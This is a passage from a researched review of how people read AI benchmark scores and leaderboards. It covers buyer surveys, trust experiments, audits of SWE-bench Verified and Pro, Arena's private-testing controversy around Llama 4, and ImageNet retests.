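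The survey therefore supports the claim that buyers look at public scores, but it offers little support for the claim that they trust them too much. Much like the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed, the buyers described using public scores to narrow their options and then running their own trials. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one executive said that all the models now performed well enough for most tasks. Many executives said they had bought ChatGPT for their companies because employees already loved it.

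*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a follow-up by the same firm, gives more detail about its methods. The firm surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies and disclosed that it is an investor in OpenAI. A research company picked the executives from its own database, not at random, and all of them worked at companies that were already deploying AI, so the results may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI. Of the executives surveyed, 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers where they could, citing trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with existing systems, none of which a leaderboard measures.

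Neither survey shows how much benchmark scores affect purchases. Executives who say they look at benchmarks might have bought the same product without them. Executives may also underrate the effect of a score they saw in a sales presentation months earlier. Measuring the effect would require comparing the choices of similar buyers who did and didn't see the scores.

Readers' complaints provide a little more evidence. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined how 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models operate. One of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, had thousands of user discussions, many about failed evaluations, outdated scores or unclear documentation. Some readers evidently check the entries closely, though those who complain are probably more careful than most.

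The examples in this literature of readers who trust leaderboards too much are mostly hypothetical. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Zhao and colleagues imagine a software engineer whose company can't afford its own tests and who picks a model using a leaderboard's comparisons. Such people may well exist, but neither example is evidence of how often people do this.

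### Experiments with stated accuracy

An experiment can show whether seeing a number changes behaviour, because the researchers decide who sees it. The most thorough experiment on accuracy figures, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), predates current language models. Members of the public read about two people who had met on a speed date, including one person's ratings of the other, and guessed whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

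In the first experiment, 1,994 people each judged 40 dates. Yin and colleagues told some that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no figure. Each figure was true of a different model, but they had picked dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between the groups came from the stated number. After 20 dates, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

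The main measure was how often people switched to the model's answer when it initially disagreed with theirs. People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. Stated accuracy had a modest effect at first, and most of it disappeared once people had seen the model's results. It explained about 6% of the variation in switching between participants before this feedback and about 1.4% after it. Yin and colleagues also measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and for that measure the figures were 3.6% and 0.7%. Paying participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

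The model was right 80% of the time, and only 3.4% of participants were at least as accurate on the first 20 dates. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and for nearly everyone that was more often the model. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model every time. The 95% figure overstated the model's accuracy, but it pushed the participants who heard it towards a better decision. Those who heard 60% and ignored the model's good advice made the more harmful mistake.

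In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues told 757 new participants that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60% or 90%. The model was actually right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Before any feedback, participants who had heard 90% followed the 55% model more often than those who had heard 60%, even though that model was barely better than a coin toss. After feedback, the difference between these groups was too small to detect. With the 100% model, the stated accuracy still affected how often people followed it after feedback.

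The third experiment, with 1,042 people, set the stated figures further apart, at 50% and 90%. This time the stated figure still had an effect after feedback, even when the model had got only 55% right. Observed accuracy also had an effect, whichever figure people had heard. A poor result in use can therefore weaken the influence of a published number without removing it.

Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues that more closely resembles choosing a model from a leaderboard. Participants chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The models differed in stated accuracy, the amount of data behind them and several other features. People paid most attention to the amount of data, the source of the model and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the data were relevant to the task, although relevance strongly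 affects whether an accuracy figure will carry over.

Explaining a model's accuracy more clearly may not help people use it better. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no test had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain what a stated accuracy meant. People understood the figure better, but they did not necessarily use the system better or get better results.

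Information about where a system fails may be more useful than a single score. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some were also told how the AI behaved on particular groups of items. These descriptions improved results for reviews and birds, but not detectably for satellite images. This gives some support to five of the eight computer scientists in Waterloo, who wanted leaderboards to break scores down by task.

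### Judging a model from a few answers

Many of the practitioners who doubted benchmarks trusted their own trials instead. A trial on a company's own work avoids the largest problem with a public score, which is that the benchmark's tasks may differ from the company's. But trials are often small, and Yin and colleagues found that people put substantial weight on a model's results over just 20 tasks. A model that gets 16 of 20 right scores 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is five times the standard error of the same score on 500 tasks, and large enough that bad luck can easily make a good model look mediocre.

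People also have to guess how a model will do on tasks they haven't tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic.

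For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not change their estimates for arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses to predict when someone would revise an estimate. It predicted that people would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. Like the practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed, they reacted more strongly to failure.

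These guesses can make a better model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who has seen both models at work may use the first only for arithmetic but trust the second with all of mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, and the second gets a third of its questions wrong. A benchmark covering all three subjects would correctly rank the second model higher.

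To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers that eight language models actually gave. They scored each case as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the predicted belief that it would be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average by its highest possible value, so that the result runs from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not. Setting it to 99 represents a user who wants to be 99% sure.

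For the first kind of user, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored lowest, at 0.466. For the cautious user, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion rests on a gap of only 0.013 between the scores of the best and worst of the eight models. Vafa and colleagues estimated it from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of actual users' beliefs. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The experiment is better evidence that people overestimate every model on the questions it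 gets wrong than that they overestimate the strongest model most.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such errors because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. In one experiment, 911 participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems, and 222 others predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. A 2023-era version of ChatGPT got 82% of the 414 problems right, against 67% for people, and was no more likely to fail the problems that people found difficult. Yet for every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3.2 points, compared with about 6.5 points for a person's.

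They also drew the wrong conclusions from ChatGPT's answers. They lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and a success on a hard problem impressed them more than a success on an easy one. If people read benchmark tables the same way, a high score on a famously difficult exam would lead them to expect too much on routine work. This is a guess, because Dreyfuss and Raux tested reactions to single problems rather than to published scores.

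Another of their experiments shows how such beliefs can lead to worse decisions. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

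For 59 of the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers. In the final choice, 34% of this group gave it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. The researchers described the AI to the other 58 as a plain "black box". Only 15% of them gave it every problem, and 73% found the best policy. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, giving the AI all of them yields a success rate of 66%, against 72% for the best policy. Some people relied on the AI too much even after watching 60 results, although presenting it as a black box reduced the problem.

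The same habit can also lead to too little trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a child's car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, though the answers were equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a set of articles, compared with 39% of the second. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so some parents turned it down because its rare failures looked odd.

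### Whether readers over-trust scores

Over-trust means relying on a score for a conclusion that the evidence behind it does not support. People who call benchmarks unreliable in interviews can still do this. Using a score isn't proof of over-trust, since even weak evidence has some value.

In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy of 90% made people follow a poor model more often. This is the clearest evidence that a published figure can mislead people who have nothing else to go on. The interviews add some indirect evidence. Hardy and colleagues' interviewees saw too much reliance on benchmarks as a serious risk, and one had heard coworkers argue for a launch based on a score. An academic field that makes publication depend on higher scores can also reward small or meaningless gains, whether or not anyone in it believes they matter.

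However, the effect of stated accuracy shrank considerably once people had seen 20 results, and most professional buyers say they run trials. Several of the computer scientists in Waterloo had paid no attention to leaderboards. The experiments also found people who trusted good systems too little. Together, the studies show that people both overestimate and underestimate AI systems, but they don't establish that the typical leaderboard reader believes the scores too readily.

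Reading scores sceptically and then using them as a filter can be sensible. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, the benchmark ranked Alder 2 first and Birch 2 second, although Birch 2 resolved more of the team's issues. Buying the top-ranked system would have been a mistake, but trying the top two on enough of its own issues would have led the team to Birch 2, the best of the four systems.

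Filtering models by benchmark score does harm when it excludes a good one. Suppose a fifth system scored 40% on the benchmark but would have resolved 60% of the team's issues. The team would never have tested it, so they could not have noticed the mistake. Buyers in this position could truthfully say that they trust only their own trials, even though they used the leaderboard to choose which models to try.

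None of these experiments showed a leaderboard to people who choose models for their work, and no published experiment appears to have done so. In 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues still listed larger surveys, studies of how leaderboards affect actual choices, and controlled tests of better designs as future work. A direct test could give engineers the same set of models to choose from and vary what they see: names and prices only, a ranking, scores with error bars, or scores broken down by task. Researchers would then record which models the engineers tried and chose, and how well the chosen models did on the engineers' own work.

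## Audits of benchmarks, leaderboards and release announcements

Most readers of a benchmark table never see the tasks behind it, so they rely on the people who designed the benchmark, the company that published the score and often the operators of a leaderboard. Auditors have checked the work of all three. An audit can show that a score is poor evidence for a claim, but it can't show how well a model does in actual use, because auditors examine only the test and how people report its results.

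### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove papers that didn't test what language models can do with text or images. This left 522 papers, which 29 specialists read, keeping the ones with a new or substantially changed benchmark.

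One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and another sorted the answers into standard categories. For 46 randomly chosen papers, the team did the review twice to see whether the answers matched. The average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. For a question with k possible answers, this corresponds to

share of matching answers = 1/k + 0.524 × (1 − 1/k),

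or about 76% for a question with two options and 64% for one with four. Many of the questions called for judgement, so the review's percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that experts define the ability (for example, "harmlessness") in many ways or have no clear definition of it. Of all the papers, then, about 37% gave a contested definition, about 41% gave one that most experts would accept, and 22% gave none.

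Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer someone's question. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did. This figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and that comparison is closer to what someone choosing a model needs.

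A benchmark may be sound even if the paper that introduced it contains no evidence of this, and other researchers may supply the evidence later. The review also gives every paper equal weight, however many people use its benchmark. It describes how researchers design benchmarks, but contains little about the scores that buyers and journalists usually see.

### What developers advertise

Those scores mostly come from company announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builners* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared for just one model. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%.

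Someone comparing new models from two companies may therefore find few benchmarks reported for both. The 63.2% figure overstates the problem, though, because it gives a benchmark that one company mentioned once the same weight as AIME 2025. A reader can still compare models on the few benchmarks that many developers report.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can also make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally good and the developer runs both on 20 benchmarks. The new model will score higher on about ten by chance. If the announcement lists only those ten, every row will show an improvement. Baack and colleagues saw only what companies published, so they couldn't measure how often this happens.

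Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its designers present as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. The company xAI first called it a coding test and later put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba variously listed it under instruction following, "post-training" and "text".

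Some of these labels are defensible, since programming problems require reasoning. But a reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a score on programming problems with a score on a chemistry exam. Broad labels can also hide a narrow range of subjects. Baack and colleagues class GPQA Diamond as a test of general knowledge, yet 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics. Its designers wrote it for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers even experts struggle to check.

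Companies sometimes kept using a benchmark after it was criticised. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in announcements came after this report. That is weak evidence that developers ignored the criticism, because the benchmark was new and nearly half the year remained. Chemistry, biology and medicine also make up only about 18% of the questions, so an error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect about 5% of the whole exam.

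Companies increasingly write the benchmarks themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. None of the 231 benchmarks in the study dealt with safety problems such as bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Companies usually report safety tests in separate technical documents, which the study left out, so this finding covers only the tests that companies advertise.

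### SWE-bench Verified

Neither review checked whether individual tasks were fair, but OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks it had published in August 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

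In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, requiring a particular way of writing the code. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail.

In 26 tasks the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour the description didn't mention. In one, from the algebra library SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three problems with a function at once, but the task describes only one. The tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

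The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that were difficult for o3, and unfair tests are one reason a task is difficult. It is easy to misread as the share of the whole benchmark that is flawed. The engineers found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of all 500. The true share may be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The best published score was already within three points of this. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made the company suspect contamination. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions this parameter and roughly which later version of the software introduced it. A programmer who knew that version could have made the same guess, so this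 example alone is not strong evidence of contamination.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. A third model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

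These examples show that all three models had seen at least some of the material. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce, so readers can't work out how much contamination raised any score. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that improvements on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. This is reasonable for small gains among the best models. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 30 tasks, about as many as the 31 suspicious ones. The audit gives much less reason to doubt that a model scoring 80% is better at real software development than one scoring 40%.

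### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks require longer and more realistic changes. OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Over eight months, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited these tasks as well, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the total. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged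 task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of Pro's tests were unfairly strict, like those in Verified. Others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Many broken tasks could still be passed. The best score, 80.3%, means about 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 69 of these. To pass the other 36 or more, the model had to meet an unstated or misleading requirement by guessing well, following the project's conventions or remembering the original solution. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the model passed at least 56, and weak tests could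 explain about 30 of those.

This correction casts less doubt on the rise in scores than on their level. The best model went from solving about 170 tasks to solving 587. Even if the later total included all 249 broken tasks and the earlier one included none, the number of sound tasks solved would have risen by 168, or 35 percentage points on the sound part of the benchmark. Contamination could still account for some of that gain, but broken tasks alone can't explain most of the progress.

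OpenAI recommended that experienced developers write new tasks for models, because old bug reports and fixes came out of long discussions between people and don't always make self-contained tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, partly follows this advice. In this benchmark series, maintainers of open-source projects write detailed criteria for a change they would accept, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

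Changing the test also changed the ranking. Cognition compares six models on the new version and the previous one, FrontierCode 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both, but SWE-2 fell from third on the old version, with 50.0%, to last on the new one, with 23.9%. A buyer choosing among the models just below the top two would have got a different answer depending on the version.

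### Which flaws lower scores and which raise them

A flawed benchmark can make models look either worse or better than they are.

| Flaw | Usual effect on scores | Evidence from the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail of the code | Lowers them | 49 of 138 difficult Verified tasks |
| Tests require unstated behaviour | Lowers them | 26 of 138 difficult Verified tasks |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers them | One of the main faults in Pro |
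| Tests check too little | Raises them | About 30 to 69 of Pro's 731 tasks |
| The model trained on the task or its solution | Raises them | Signs in all three models that OpenAI questioned about Verified |

The audit of Verified was unlikely to find tests that check too little, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and weak tests are easy to pass. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites separate work by Yu and colleagues that found insufficient tests in 26 of Verified's 500 tasks (5.2%).

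Unfair tests can also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. In an invented example, two equally skilled models each solve 80% of Verified's other 418 tasks. One was not trained on the benchmark and fails all 82 flawed tasks, so it scores about 67%. The other has memorized enough hidden details to pass half of the 82, so it scores about 75%. Memorization can therefore raise a model's rank even when both models face the same tests. A strict test that stopped every model equally would lower all the scores without changing their order.

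### Audits by language models

Expert reviews of this kind take a lot of work. OpenAI's check of 138 Verified tasks required more than 800 individual reviews. Wang and colleagues gave most of the work to an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.7. One agent collects a benchmark's instructions, answers and grading code, and another looks for faults and cites the file containing each one. They ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported that 25.7% had a major fault, meaning one that made the task unsolvable as written.

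The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and above 40% for medical and safety benchmarks. The answer to a mathematics problem is usually a single number, which is easy to check. Many safety tasks need a longer answer, and the grader is often another language model, which introduces its own errors.

Human reviewers then checked 56 major faults that the agent had reported in 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly right. If 73% of the flagged tasks in the whole collection were truly faulty, the share of faulty tasks would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the agent also misses faults. A version that could also read models' attempts found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed. The true share could therefore be above or below 25.7%.

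The version of the auditor that read models' attempts reported major faults in SWE-bench Verified. People checked a sample of 25 of these faults and fully confirmed 92% of them. The auditor had also flagged both of the unfair tasks that OpenAI described, without having seen OpenAI's article.

When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Part of such a rise could come from the method itself, because an auditor that sees a model fail may look harder for a fault in the task, and removing tasks that a model failed always raises its score. Wang and colleagues report a test against this explanation, but a higher score after cleaning is still less convincing than a confirmed fault in a particular task, which anyone can inspect.

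### Llama 4 on Arena

A leaderboard can also mislead people even when nothing is wrong with its questions. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* recounts that in April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, the site that ranks models by users' votes. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one Arena had ranked.

In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily miss that phrase in a paragraph promoting the downloadable model.

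The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, and often used emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality.

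The score of 1417 may have been a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental version, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about another model. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company, later described a similar problem with other Llama 4 results, telling the *Financial Times* that they "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Every score reported this way can be accurate even though no single model achieves them all.

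### Private testing on Arena

Meta had also tested many versions before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private Meta models and 10 from Google, using about 5,800 contests collected from Arena between January and March 2025. Companies could test several variants at once and didn't have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

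"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which the same Cohere model was entered in Arena twice under different names. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the gap was only about 1.1 standard errors.

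Arena replied that the margins overlap and that the experiment doesn't show a substantial difference. This is correct, but the researchers knew the copies were identical and were arguing that a company could publish the luckier result. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and this 38-point gap is less likely to be luck alone.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about how much a company could gain. The researchers simulated this gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It calculated that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that fresh votes would gradually remove that gain.

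The two ratings in the Cohere experiment each had a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good variants had the same standard error, the best would be rated roughly 22 points too high on average. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. This excess is far smaller than the largest simulated gain, but enough to move a model past several close rivals. Arena is also right that the excess shrinks with more votes. If a model's first 3,000 votes made it look 11 points too good, another 3,000 from new users would roughly halve the excess, though the company may already have announced the model's rank by then.

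If the variants really differ, voters may prefer the best one, and this advantage lasts. Arena considers helping companies find their best model a benefit of testing. Users benefit only if the qualities that win votes also help with their work, and Llama 4's emoticons are a reason to doubt that they do.

The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits for other tasks were limited.

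Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't apply to votes by people. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is for existing models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena's data. The experiment is good evidence that training on this data improves results on similar questions, but weaker evidence of how far it would raise a model on the leaderboard.

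Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that since March 2024 any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories, possibly because these laboratories didn't know about the policy or had few variants to test. Willison was disappointed that Arena, in its first response, avoided the complaint about choosing the best variant and stressed instead that only publicly released models receive a published score.

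The researchers proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and limit private testing to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena instead promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten equally good variants would avoid the label, even though, with the same standard error of 11 points, its best score would be about 17 points too high on average. Publishing the number of variants beside every score would be simpler and would also cover companies that tested ten or fewer.

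### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a general rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against contamination and the remaining uncertainty. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would also report a score on that part.

This would correct some of the problems described here with little extra work. OpenAI already knows which tasks it judged broken, but it published no task-by-task list for either benchmark, so nobody else can recalculate a score with those tasks removed. For a benchmark that has never been audited, automated tools make a first pass affordable, as long as people check the results.

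Disclosure alone may not change how companies advertise. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI warned of possible memorisation beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced the model in April 2026, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still reported the scores. Readers can't judge from a footnote how much difference memorisation made, but they could compare the score with a second one on tasks that show no sign of it.

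On Verified, the second score would favour o3, because OpenAI chose which tasks to audit by looking at o3's failures. Removing the 82 flawed tasks would take away tasks that o3 often failed, but leave in any unfair ones that o3 passed and another model failed. Auditing a random sample, or every task that any of the compared models failed, would be fairer. Removing tasks also makes scores less precise. For a score of 80%, cutting Pro from 731 tasks to the 482 that the engineers considered sound would raise the standard error from about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

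Publishing hidden requirements is riskier. A note that a test requires a function called get_annotation would help people interpret past scores, but a model trained on that note could then pass the test. Repairing or removing such a task would be better than publishing the requirement and continuing to use the task. This risk doesn't apply to retired benchmarks.

Ganhotra also wants the rule to cover companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them. OpenAI favours new tests with private tasks because keeping them private protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors. An independent auditor with confidential access could check the tasks without making them public, although readers would have to trust the auditor.

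To prevent the confusion over Llama 4, the proposed list would also have needed to include exactly which version of the model produced each score, whether customers could use that version, and how many other versions the company tested. These facts are easy to publish, and they matter even when every benchmark task is sound.

Even a complete audit trail would not settle what a score means for a particular buyer. The engineering manager's coding system, for example, resolved 300 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 60%. If all 300 were among the 418 tasks without a known flaw, the system would have resolved about 72% of those. The manager would then have a better estimate of how well the system makes small fixes to popular Python projects, but would still not know how well it works on the company's own code.

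## Retests of reported gains on new data and under equal conditions

An audit can reveal unfair tasks, but not whether a reported gain would also appear on new tasks. To find out, researchers repeat a published comparison and change one thing. They may write new test items, tune the older method as carefully as the newer one, or test the same model through a different product.

### New photographs for ImageNet

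By 2019, researchers had competed on ImageNet for almost ten years. They routinely chose designs and settings by their accuracy on the same public test photographs, so some of their progress might have applied only to those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set the same way as the first.

The researchers took photographs from Flickr, which the original team had also used, and chose only those uploaded in about the same period. Paid online workers then saw a grid of 48 candidates for a category and selected the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected those. For each category, they chose ten new photographs with a spread of selection rates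 similar to that of the originals. They removed mislabelled photographs by hand, which left 10,000.

More than 65 published models took the new test, and all of them did worse. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues equate to roughly five years of progress. The order of the models barely changed, however, and a straight line described the relationship well:

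new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

An improvement from 70% to 80% on the old photographs therefore corresponds to one from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, a gain of 11.1 points. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. More than 30 models scored between 3 and 15 points lower on the new test, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On both benchmarks, the models' rankings and gains carried over to the new test, but their scores did not.

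This pattern is strong evidence against the suspicion that prompted the study, which was that researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by a similar amount, which would leave the models' ranking and the gains intact.

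Gains can grow on a new test simply because it is harder. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every photograph has a difficulty and every classifier a skill s:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

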